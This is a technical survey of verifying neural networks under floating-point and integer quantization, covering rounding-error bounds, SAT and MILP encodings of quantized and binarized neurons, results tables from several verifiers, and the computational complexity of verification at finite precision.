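Murray's reading of the source code also casts some doubt on the developers' claim that GPUPoly covers every summation order. As shipped, GPUPoly widens each product by one unit in its last place and rounds its own additions outward, but it makes no other allowance for rounding in the network's additions. This isn't enough for a single sum. If a float32 verifier did the same with the earlier 64 terms and added them in pairs, its lower bound would be 45, yet a program that adds from left to right returns 0. Murray takes the developers' claim as given. Anyone who relies on GPUPoly for a platform with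 an unknown summation order should ask for the proof.

### Float16 and below

Neither GPUPoly nor Murray's certifier certified anything in float16, even when Murray's used the float64 measurements. For the earlier neuron with 784 inputs and weights of up to 0.05, the allowance rises from about 0.0018 in float32 to 18 in float16. In the 8-bit format FP8 E4M3, γ_784 is about 4 × 10^20.

The actual errors are far smaller than this worst-case bound, which assumes that every rounding error is as large as it can be. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic on Modern Computing* (2024) describes such bounds as a dramatic overestimate, especially for long calculations in low precision. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) derives smaller bounds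 by treating rounding errors as random with an average of zero. The errors then partly cancel, and γ_n shrinks from about n·u to about λ√n·u, where λ sets the probability that the bound holds. If the weights also average zero, as they roughly do in many trained networks, the bound no longer grows with n.

On two networks trained on Fashion MNIST, this last bound came closest to the errors that Beuzeville and colleagues measured. But they set λ = 1, as is customary in such experiments, and at that value their theorem guarantees nothing, because its bound on the chance of failure exceeds 1. For the digit classifier specified earlier, which has 25,408 products, keeping the chance of failure to one in a million requires λ of about 7. That would reduce the float16 value of γ_784 from 0.47 to about 0.10, which is useful but a much smaller reduction than replacing n with √n alone would give.

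A more basic objection to using these bounds in a certificate is that ordinary rounding isn't random. The same program makes the same errors on the same input every time. An attacker can search for an input where the errors add up instead of cancelling, as Jia and Rinard did, and the certificate has to cover that input too. The assumption does hold for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. A verifier could then bound the chance of a wrong answer on each run, which is a different guarantee from a certificate.

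The same paper has a worst-case result that could extend Murray's method to activation functions that round, such as tanh. It shows that the computed output is exactly what the real-number model would give if each weight in a layer with n inputs changed by a relative amount of at most about (n + ℓ/κ_φ)u. Here ℓ measures the rounding error of the activation function in units of u (2 for tanh in the paper), and κ_φ is the function's condition number, the relative change in its output per relative change in its input. Tanh is almost flat for large inputs, so κ_φ is close to zero and the bound becomes very large. Beuzeville and colleagues therefore recommend computing activation functions more precisely than the rest of the network.

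*Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference guided by componentwise forward error* (El Arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) analyses the rounding error of each neuron separately. The relative error of a neuron's sum is proportional to the sum's condition number, Σ|w_i·x_i| divided by |Σ w_i·x_i|. This is 1 if all the products have the same sign, and about 34 million for the float32 sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The activation function then multiplies the relative error by its own condition number, which for a ReLU is 0 when the sum is clearly negative, because the output is then 0 whatever the rounding error.

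They used this to run networks in mixed precision. The program computes each layer in FP8, estimates each neuron's condition number from the result, and recomputes only the sensitive neurons in float16. On ReLU networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, it recomputed at most a quarter of the sums and could match the accuracy of running everything in float16. With tanh, the savings were smaller, and the settings that saved time were less accurate than running everything in float16.

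This analysis does not yet provide a certificate, because it applies to one input at a time and assumes that nothing overflows. The FP8 estimates are also sometimes wrong, so the program leaves a few sensitive neurons in low precision. But the error formula lets each sum have its own precision. A certifier for modern accelerators needs this, because most of them multiply low-precision numbers and add the products in a wider format.

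The product of two float16 numbers has at most 22 significant bits, so float32 can hold it exactly. If the program adds the products in float32 and rounds only the final sum to float16, the allowance for the neuron above falls from 18 to about 0.02. Murray names this as future work and expects it to make sound certificates possible in low precision. But the certifier would have to model the actual hardware. Some matrix units align several terms and cut off their low bits instead of rounding after each addition, so γ_n in its present form doesn't apply to them.

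## Verifying integer-quantized networks exactly

Worst-case rounding allowances are too large for float16, but a verifier doesn't need them for integer networks, even though these use fewer bits. Integer sums are exact, so the program rounds only when it rescales each sum, and the verifier can model that step exactly.

### What integers settle and what they leave open

The sums are exact only if the accumulator is wide enough. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives 2k + log2(n) + 1 bits as a safe width for a sum of n products of k-bit numbers. A neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit numbers needs 27 bits, and a 32-bit accumulator is safe for up to 32,768 products.

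If the accumulator wraps around on overflow, so that the number after the highest is the lowest, every order of addition still gives the same result. The order can matter if the accumulator caps the sum instead. Take 5 + 5 − 5 in a 4-bit accumulator that holds −8 to 7. With wrapping, 5 + 5 gives −6, and subtracting 5 gives 5, the correct answer. With capping, 5 + 5 gives 7, and subtracting 5 gives 2, but 5 + (5 − 5) gives 5.

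The specification still has to describe the rescaling step, which published verifiers model in different ways. Suppose values have four fraction bits, a neuron's products add up to 57, and its bias is 0.53.

- Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, shift the sum of the products first, which gives 3, and then add a bias of 8. The result is 11.
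- Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, store the bias with twice as many fraction bits, as 136, and add it before the shift. 193/16 rounds down to 12.
- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, add 57/16 and 8 and round to the nearest integer, which is also 12.

A proof about one of these versions doesn't cover a program that uses another, and the papers don't always make clear which version they use. Giacobbe and colleagues describe their rounding as towards zero, but the shift in their formula rounds negative numbers down, so −5 shifted by two bits becomes −2 instead of −1. A worked example by Mistry and colleagues clamps 8-bit values to the range −256 to 255, while their general formula gives −128 to 127. All three encodings rescale by powers of two, but TensorFlow Lite multiplies by a whole number before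 it shifts, so a verifier for it would need one more constant factor in each neuron.

### Rounding floating-point sums to a grid

A floating-point program can get the same benefit from the coarse grid that Jia and Rinard propose, in which a layer's inputs are multiples of s0 and its weights are multiples of s1. Let E be a bound on the error of any implementation the program might use. If

s0·s1 > 2E,

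rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s0·s1 recovers the exact value.

For direct sums, a coarse enough grid makes even this rounding unnecessary. Float32 can represent every multiple of s0·s1 up to 2^24·s0·s1. If the absolute values of a neuron's products add up to less than this limit, every partial sum is exact, whatever the order of addition. With s0 = s1 = 1/32, the limit is 16,384, far above the sums in an ordinary image classifier. The extra rounding is still useful for Winograd convolution, because its larger versions multiply by fractions such as 1/6 that no binary format can represent exactly.

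The next layer's inputs must also be multiples of s0, so the program has to round again before that layer. This effectively makes it a quantized network running on floating-point hardware, and the verifier has to model the second rounding as it would in an integer network.

### One neuron as a bit-vector formula

SMT solvers can reason about the operations that processors perform on *bit-vectors*, which are fixed-length strings of bits. Giacobbe and colleagues used this capability to build what they describe as the first complete verifier for networks quantized to several bits.

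An example network by Zhang and colleagues contains a neuron with weights 9 and −20 and no bias. All values have four fraction bits, so the weights stand for 0.5625 and −1.25. The inputs are 10 and 2, and each may change by up to 4, so x1 lies between 6 and 14 and x2 between 0 and 6 (inputs can't be negative). The output can be any integer from 0 to 63. In the style of Giacobbe's encoding, the neuron becomes three statements:

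- s = 9·x1 − 20·x2
- t = s shifted right by 4 bits
- y = 0 if t is negative, 63 if t is above 63, and t otherwise

For the inputs 10 and 2, s is 50, or 00110010 in binary. Dropping the last four bits leaves 0011, so y = 3. For the inputs 6 and 6, s is −66, or 10111110 in two's complement. Shifting right by four bits copies the sign bit into the empty places and gives 11111011, which is −5, so y = 0.

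As with floating point, the solver turns the statements for all the neurons into logic gates, but it needs far fewer gates. A shift by a fixed number of places needs none, and multiplying by 9 takes one addition, x1 + 8·x1.

Because integer sums are exact, a verifier can also encode a neuron's additions in any order without changing the result, which it can't do with floating point. Giacobbe and colleagues split each long sum into halves, then quarters, and so on, instead of adding the products one at a time. For a 6-bit network, this cut the median solving time from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes. With 7 or more bits, the solver finished within 16 hours only when they split the sums this way.

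### The same neuron as integer linear constraints

A mixed-integer linear program has no shift operation, so the verifier has to express rounding through inequalities. In the version by Mistry and colleagues, t is a whole number and η stands for (9·x1 − 20·x2)/16. The constraints are

η − 15/16 ≤ t ≤ η.

For inputs 10 and 2, η is 3.125, so t must lie between 2.1875 and 3.125, and the only whole number in that range is 3. Every input leaves exactly one possible value for t, because η is a multiple of 1/16 and its fractional part is therefore at most 15/16. Clamping t to the allowed range then takes two choices, each with its own 0-or-1 variable, as in the MILP encoding of an ordinary ReLU.

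Subtracting too little could produce a false certificate. If the constraint were η − 1/2 ≤ t, an input with η = 3.9375 would need a whole number t between 3.4375 and 3.9375. There isn't one, so the solver would treat that input as impossible and miss it if it were a counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues combine the rounding and the clamp. They give each possible output value its own 0-or-1 variable. In this region η is at most 126/16 = 7.875, which rounds to 8, so the neuron needs nine variables, v0 to v8:

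- v0 + v1 + … + v8 = 1
- y = v1 + 2·v2 + … + 8·v8
- η < 0.5·v0 + 1.5·v1 + … + 7.5·v7 + M·v8
- η ≥ −M·v0 + 0.5·v1 + 1.5·v2 + … + 7.5·v8

M is a very large number that removes the lower limit for v0 and the upper limit for v8. At η = 3.125, only v3 = 1 satisfies both inequalities, because 3.125 lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so y = 3. Without the limits on the inputs, the neuron would need 64 variables. Gurobi, the solver that both groups use, doesn't accept strict inequalities, so Zhang and colleagues add a constant between 0 and 1/16 to the left side of the third line and use ≤. The result is equivalent because both sides of the original inequality are multiples of 1/16.

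Both encodings describe the integer program exactly, but Gurobi solves them in floating point. Mistry and colleagues recommend subtracting 1 − 2^(−2B) for B-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, this differs from 1 by less than 2.4 × 10^−10, far below Gurobi's default tolerance of 10^−6, so the solver could accept t = 2 when η is exactly 3. That could cause a false alarm but not a false certificate. Subtracting a number halfway between the two limits (31/32 in the example) avoids the problem for small shifts.

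The more serious risk is that Gurobi wrongly reports that no solution exists, since both verifiers treat that report as a proof. The bit-vector approach doesn't have this weakness, because a SAT solver works only with true and false and never rounds. This is a good reason to prefer bit-vectors for guarantees that others will rely on, whenever the solver can finish.

### Why the real-number result doesn't settle the question

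A network with more bits does not always behave more like the real-number model, because rounding to a finer grid can move a particular value further from the true one. Giacobbe and colleagues use the example of 5/16, which rounds to 1/2 with one fraction bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three.

Suppose a hidden neuron always outputs its bias of 5/16, the next layer multiplies this by 16 to get the score of class A, and class B always scores 4.5. In the real-number model, A scores 5 and wins. When the network is quantized with one fraction bit, A scores 8 and wins. With two fraction bits it scores 4 and loses, and with three it scores 6 and wins.

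Robustness can change in the same way. Giacobbe and colleagues construct a network with four hidden neurons. It is robust around one input when quantized with one or three fraction bits, but not with two. Around another input, only the version with two fraction bits is robust.

They then measured how often this matters in a trained network, an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They trained it in floating point, then rounded its weights to between 6 and 10 bits. For 300 test images, they checked whether changing each pixel by 1 level (or 2 levels for the last 100 images) could change the answer. They also checked the real-number model with Reluplex, an SMT-based verifier. All the checks finished for 244 of the images, and the percentages below refer to those.

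| Bits | Median time per image | Robust only in the real-number model | Robust only when quantized | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |

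The third column matters most for a guarantee, because a certificate for the real-number model would be false for those quantized networks. The 25% at 6 bits overstates the danger, though. The 6-bit network misclassifies 26.6% of the unmodified images, so most of these failures probably come from lost accuracy, which ordinary testing would reveal. The 0.4% at 9 and 10 bits is a single image.

In this table, robust accuracy never falls as the number of bits rises, but some images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10. At 10 bits, 20% of the attacks that Reluplex found on the real-number model failed on the quantized network.

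Searching for attacks directly on the quantized network is much faster than verifying it, but failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. A standard gradient-based attack found every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed about a tenth of them at 7 bits. Gradients are less informative when the output changes in steps.

The method also works for other properties. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores and gave the solver two copies of it, with inputs that differed only in gender. The largest possible difference between the two predictions was 15 points with 10-bit quantization and 22 points with 6-bit quantization. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed this increase.

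### Faster verifiers for multi-bit networks

Waiting hours for each image is impractical. Henzinger and colleagues show that part of the difficulty is inherent, because verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard for one class of specifications. But they also made the bit-vector approach much faster, mainly by computing an interval for each neuron's value before calling the solver.

In the example neuron, the intervals show that s lies between −66 and 126, so it fits in 8 bits instead of the 14 that the general formula allows. Since t can't exceed 7, the formula doesn't need the clamp at 63. A third improvement is to reuse multiplications. If the formula already contains 3·x, shifting that result one place to the left gives 6·x.

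Removing unnecessary clamps accounts for nearly all of the gain. On the MNIST network, the full method solved 318 of 391 checks. It solved only 88 without clamp removal, but 315 without the narrower bit-vectors and 316 without the shared multiplications. Its median time was 5 seconds, compared with 2,798 seconds for Giacobbe's encoding with the same SAT solver, counting only the checks that each method finished.

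Both groups that turned to integer programming in 2022 tested their verifiers on this 6-bit network. The table shows the share of checks each method finished, whether the answer was "robust" or a counterexample. The radius is in pixel levels.

| Radius | Giacobbe's encoding | Henzinger and colleagues | Mistry and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
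| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 100% |

The machines and time limits differed, but not by enough to explain the last two columns. Mistry and colleagues allowed three minutes per check. Zhang and colleagues allowed two hours, but their verifier completed all 391 checks in a total of about 17 minutes on a single thread.

Mistry's integer-programming method cut the mean time per MNIST check from 90 seconds to 5.5, but the median was about 5 seconds for both methods, so integer programming mainly helps with the hard cases. Its solving time also stayed fairly stable from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers, because Gurobi stores every number in float64 regardless of the network's format. An older bit-vector encoding timed out on every check beyond 4 bits.

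The largest networks that Mistry and colleagues verified have two hidden layers of 256 neurons, with about 270,000 parameters, and use 8-bit numbers. With eight threads, their integer-programming tool finished all 100 checks on one of them, taking an average of 162 seconds each. The older bit-vector encoding did better on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. It timed out on 5 of 180 checks, compared with 20 for the integer-programming tool, even with eight threads.

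A network's size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons at several bit widths. At a radius of 6 levels, their verifier finished 4% of the checks on the 6-bit version within two hours, but it finished all of them on the 8-bit version, averaging half a second each. They found that the networks with more bits were more robust, and checks are hardest when the radius is close to the point where robustness fails. Checks at very large radii are often easy because the solver soon finds a counterexample.

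### Training networks that are easy to verify

If robust networks are easier to verify, it makes sense to train for robustness. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues do this in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022), using intervals that follow the integer arithmetic. Their verifier runs entirely on a GPU.

For each input, they keep the middle of its interval and the distance from there to either end. In the example neuron, the middles are 10 and 3 and the distances are 4 and 3. The middle of the sum is 9·10 − 20·3 = 30, and its distance is 9·4 + 20·3 = 96, so the sum lies between −66 and 126. Shifting and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to both ends shows that the true output must lie between 0 and 7.

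If the final intervals don't prove robustness, the verifier searches for an attack. If it finds none, it splits the widest input interval in two and tries again. This procedure is complete because there are finitely many integer inputs. In the worst case it splits until each box contains a single input, where the interval calculation is the same as the network's own. The example has only 9 × 7 = 63 inputs, but an MNIST image with a radius of 4 can have 9^784, so in practice the verifier has to finish long before it reaches single inputs.

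Training uses the same intervals, penalizing the network whenever the upper bound for a wrong class reaches the lower bound for the correct one. It also rounds the weights and activations so that the network adapts to its low precision, which is called *quantization-aware training*. Giacobbe and colleagues instead rounded a network that they had already trained.

The table gives the share of test images that each method classified correctly and then proved robust. Lechner and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 8-bit numbers and allowed 20 seconds per image. The results of Henzinger and colleagues are for the smaller 6-bit networks.

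| Data and method | Accuracy | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1% | 99% (subset of images) | 53% |
| MNIST, Lechner and colleagues | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| Fashion MNIST, Lechner and colleagues | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Lechner and colleagues, strong weight penalty | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
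| CIFAR-10, Lechner and colleagues, weak weight penalty | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the training. When Lechner and colleagues switched off the splitting, the share of undecided MNIST images at radius 4 rose only from 3.47% to 3.51%. A network not trained this way would probably gain much less from their verifier.

Exact verification required no loss of accuracy on the two simpler tasks, but on CIFAR-10 the networks were either accurate or provably robust, not both. This is partly because of the clamp. During training, the wide intervals often reach the lowest or highest value the format allows, even when the network's actual values don't. A small change to the weights then has no effect on the bounds, so training gets no signal about how to improve them. Lechner and colleagues suggest letting the allowed range adapt to the intervals.

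On simple tasks, using few bits doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. With quantization-aware training, a network by Zhang and colleagues with one hidden layer of 64 neurons reached 96.80% on MNIST at 4 bits and 97.10% at 8 bits. But it was less robust with fewer bits. Among the images for which the verifier could determine the largest radius at which the image was still robust, that radius averaged 5 levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. A developer who chooses the bit width by accuracy alone could lose much of the robustness without noticing.

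A developer who builds a verifier on a training framework should also check how the framework handles integers. Many frameworks simulate quantized arithmetic in float32, which is exact only while every integer sum stays below 2^24. With 8-bit values, a sum of about 500 products can exceed that limit.

### Faulty weights and small floating-point formats

All of these proofs assume that the stored weights are correct. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses attacks that flip bits in the weights, producing a network that an ordinary certificate doesn't cover. A single flip can do a lot of damage. For example, flipping the first bit of an 8-bit weight turns 3 into −125.

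Some new accelerators use 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers instead of integers, and part of the integer approach still works for them. The common 4-bit format contains 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Every product of two such numbers is a multiple of 1/4 and at most 36 in absolute value. Float32 can represent every multiple of 1/4 up to 2^22, so it can add more than 100,000 of these products exactly, in any order.

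FP8 E4M3 products summed in float32 don't have this property. They can be as large as 200,704 and as small as 2^−18, and holding both in one sum takes 36 bits of precision, while float32 has 24. Unless the accumulator has more than 36 bits of precision, the order of addition can matter. It can also matter for 4-bit numbers if the network gives each block of values its own scale factor, as many 4-bit schemes do, because adding the results of different blocks can require rounding.

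Rounding to the 4-bit format is a function with a few steps, so the integer constraints of Zhang and colleagues could describe it too, although the steps would have unequal widths. For example, values between 2.5 and 3.5 round to 3, and values between 3.5 and 5 round to 4. The encoding would also have to follow the format's rule for ties, since Zhang and colleagues always round them up.

### Binarized networks

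In a *binarized network*, the extreme case of quantization, every weight and hidden value is 1 or −1. The product of an input and its weight is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. If a neuron has *n* inputs and *a* of them match their weights, the products sum to 2*a* − *n*, so the verifier only has to count matches.

Suppose a neuron has five inputs and a bias of −2.3, and outputs 1 when its total is at least zero. The total is 2a − 5 − 2.3, where a is the number of inputs that match their weights, so a must be at least 3.65. Since a is a whole number, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least four inputs match. A bias of −2 would give the same rule, so a small rounding error in the bias matters only if it changes the required count.

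This rule is easy to write for a SAT solver. Let m1 to m5 be true for the inputs that match, and let y be true if the neuron outputs 1. If y is true, at most one input fails to match, so every pair of inputs must contain a match. That takes ten short conditions, one for each pair. Five more conditions state that y is true whenever four of the inputs match. For integer programming, with 1 for true and 0 for false, two constraints are enough:

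4y ≤ m1 + m2 + m3 + m4 + m5 ≤ 3 + 2y.

Listing every combination is impossible for a neuron with hundreds of inputs, so practical SAT encodings add variables that keep a running count.

Two research groups introduced SAT encodings of binarized networks in 2018, and one also gave a version with integer linear constraints. Zhang and colleagues say their encoding generalizes that work to more bits.

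Jia and Rinard published an exact verifier for binarized networks in 2020. Its encoding also allows a third weight value, zero, which makes the neuron ignore that input and leaves fewer matches to count. Lechner and colleagues say the verifier scales better because Jia and Rinard trained the networks so that SAT solvers could handle them more efficiently. As with 8-bit networks, a developer who is free to choose the network can choose one that is easier to verify.

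The share of inputs in a region that change the answer is also much easier to measure for binarized networks than for other networks. Some tools estimate it by counting the solutions of the SAT formula. Others convert the network into a decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests on which counting is fast. Zhang and colleagues think decision diagrams are very hard to extend to networks with more bits, because the number of possible values becomes too large.

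Jia and Rinard cite binarized networks as a case where verification is both sound and complete. But because each weight has only two values, a binarized network usually needs more neurons to match the accuracy of a network with more precise weights, and on harder tasks it may not match it. Henzinger and colleagues note that binarized networks are not very common in practice. Multi-bit verifiers are therefore the relevant tools for most deployed networks, but so far they have produced exact proofs mainly for small image classifiers and control networks.

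## The computational complexity of verification at finite precision

Exact verifiers for quantized networks handle much smaller networks than the best verifiers for the real-number model. This may be because the tools are less mature or because the problem is harder. Henzinger and colleagues gave the first evidence that it is harder, but later work shows that their result depends on conditions that actual number formats don't meet. For a network in a given format, such as 8-bit integers or float32, exact verification is in the same complexity class as verification over the reals. But complexity classes describe only worst-case difficulty, and the real-number problem is still easier to solve in practice.

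### NP, PSPACE and NEXPTIME

Complexity classes group yes-or-no problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. In verification, the problem is whether a counterexample exists, and the description consists of the network, the region and the property. Time or memory is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length.

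A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a *witness*, a piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. It is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with polynomial memory, however long that takes. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the witness may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

Each class contains the one before it. Seiferas, Fischer and Meyer proved in 1978 that NEXPTIME is larger than NP, but nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to whether a verifier is complete. The P versus NP question, whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem*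 (2026).

Membership in NP guarantees a short witness, a counterexample, only when a property fails. Nobody knows of an equally short witness for every property that holds, and most complexity theorists doubt that such witnesses always exist. This is one reason the proofs that Marabou records can become so long.

### Why verification over the reals is NP-complete

A *linear specification* describes the region and the violation with linear inequalities, such as limits on each pixel and a margin at or below zero. In 2017, Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, published a proof that verifying ReLU networks with such specifications is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

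Proving that the problem is NP-complete requires showing that it is in NP. The obvious witness is a counterexample, which a program can check by running the network. But a real-number input can have infinitely many digits, and Katz and colleagues gave no limit on the counterexample's length.

Sälzer and Lange use a different witness, a list that states whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Fixing these states makes the network a linear function, because each active ReLU passes its input through and each inactive one returns zero. The region, the network's equations, the violation and the listed states then form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. A counterexample exists exactly when at least one list gives a program with a solution.

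The digit classifier specified earlier has 32 ReLUs, so there are 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible lists of which ReLUs are on and which are off. A verifier that uses branch and bound tries to rule out most of them in large groups. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

This argument also repairs the original one. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose values are reasonably short fractions. Every network with a counterexample therefore has one short enough to write down.

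The other half has to show that the problem is NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network for this single clause computes

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(c − a − b, 0),

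where each input lies between 0 and 1. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |a − ½| = max(½ − a, 0) + max(a − ½, 0).

The three absolute values add up to 1.5 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The last term subtracts 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and subtracts nothing for the other seven.

| a | b | c | Sum of absolute values | Subtracted | y |
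|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So y reaches 1.5 only at assignments that satisfy the clause. The network for a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs in a single hidden layer, and it can output n/2 only if the formula has a solution. A fast way to verify that the output never reaches n/2 would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

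The earlier proof fails in the step meant to force each input to be close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues used max(ε − x, 0) + max(x + ε − 1, 0), where ε is a small constant, and claimed that the result lies between 0 and ε only when x is near 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1, an input of 0.5 gives 0, so a variable that is neither true nor false passes the test.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even when every weight and bias is zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number.

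### Networks already in a given format

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, ask the same question about finite precision. If the network's weights are already in the format that the program uses, a counterexample is a witness that is short and quick to check, so the problem is in NP. For the digit classifier, the counterexample is an image of 784 bytes, and checking it takes one run of the program. The argument covers integers and floating point with any rounding or overflow rule, because the check follows the same rule as the program.

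An unknown summation order doesn't change this. The witness can include the order that produced the violation, since a short list of pairs describes that order. Finding the worst order may still be hard, as Szász and colleagues conjecture.

Verification is still NP-hard at finite precision. The network used in the reduction from 3-SAT needs only simple weights such as ½ and 1, which almost any format represents exactly, and enough bits to store sums as large as roughly the number of clauses.

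Alsmann and colleagues also consider *bit-vector specifications*, which can refer to the individual bits of a number through bitwise AND, OR and NOT. Such a specification can require an integer score to be even by requiring its last bit to be 0, a condition that no set of linear inequalities can express. A program can still evaluate the specification quickly on a given input and output, so a counterexample remains a witness, and the problem remains NP-complete.

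### When the bit width is a number in the description

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula and the description gives the bit width in binary. The second condition matters because a short binary number can specify a very large width. For example, writing 2^30 in binary takes 31 digits, but a number of that width has more than a billion bits.

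The proof translates formulas such as "for every a, there is a b that differs from a" into networks, using one bit for each case. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In this formula a can be 0 or 1, so two-bit numbers are enough. The network outputs the constant 01 for a, with one bit for each possible value, and takes b from its input. The specification requires the two numbers to differ in every position. The input 10 differs from 01 in both positions, so the formula is true. The first bit of the input is the b to choose when a is 0, and the second is the b to choose when a is 1.

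The formula "there is a b that differs from every a" translates differently because b can no longer depend on a. The network copies the first bit of b into the second position, so b can only be 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both positions, so the formula is false.

A formula with 30 "for every" variables has 2^30 cases, so each number in the network has over a billion bits. The network stays small because a few dozen neurons per variable can build these long bit patterns by shifting and adding. One bitwise formula then tests all the cases at once.

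Henzinger and colleagues concluded that the extra difficulty comes from the quantized network, since checking whether a bit-vector formula can be true is only an NP problem. They suggested that this helps explain why tools for quantized networks lag behind. Alsmann and colleagues reply that the specification language is responsible, and that quantization is not. They also point out that Henzinger and colleagues proved only a lower bound, which readers often mistake for PSPACE-completeness. Their own results for the different versions of the problem are:

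| What the description contains | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Network with exact fractions, computed exactly | NP-complete | Not applicable |
| Network already quantized to a given format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Network with exact fractions, plus a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Network with exact fractions, plus a floating-point format whose exponent width is constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
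| Network with exact fractions, plus any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The increase requires both of Henzinger's conditions. The specification language alone can't explain it, because bit-vector formulas cause no increase in the second row.

The difference comes from the length of the witness, which is an input to the network. If the network is given in a format with billion-bit numbers, each weight takes a billion bits to write down, so a billion-bit input is no longer than the network's description. In the last three rows, the weights can be short fractions such as 1/2 or 3/4, and the width is a separate number with 31 binary digits. A billion-bit input is then exponentially longer than the description. A program that writes it down and checks it needs exponential time, which places the problem in NEXPTIME but not in NP.

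For fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is in PSPACE. Their method guesses the input one bit at a time, starting from the lowest, without storing the whole input. This works like adding two long numbers by hand, which requires only the current column and a carry. The method stores only the carries, the position, the information needed for rounding and which ReLUs are active, all of which fits in polynomial memory.

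Floating-point addition first shifts one number by the difference between the exponents, so the column-by-column method would have to store all the bits in between, and there can be exponentially many. If the exponent width is constant (bfloat16 and float32 both have 8 exponent bits), the shift is bounded by a constant and the method still works. For floating-point formats in general, nobody knows whether the problem is in PSPACE or is NEXPTIME-hard.

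The results in the linear column are less certain in the last three rows. The proof there relies on linear programs having short solutions, and assumes that rounding the weights to the format takes polynomial time. That assumption fails for a billion-bit format, where 1/3 alone takes a billion bits to write. It holds for ordinary formats, but the PSPACE results depend on much larger ones.

Alsmann and colleagues justify the separate width with the example of a developer who imports a network along with a recommended bit width, written in decimal. But real widths run from 1 to 64 bits, so how they are written makes little difference. The second row is the relevant one for a developer verifying a particular deployed network. The PSPACE results don't explain why solvers take hours on some 6-bit networks.

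### Graph networks are harder

Verifying graph neural networks at finite precision can be PSPACE-complete even without enormous numbers or bit-vector formulas. These networks process graphs such as social networks, in which nodes represent accounts and edges represent friendships. Each layer computes every node's new values from its current values and the sum of its neighbours' values.

*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) considers properties such as "the network identifies every account that sends at least 100 messages per minute as a bot". The specification is linear, and the problem is already PSPACE-hard with 3-bit numbers. The bit width can't be a source of difficulty, because the paper counts a width of n bits as n symbols in the description.

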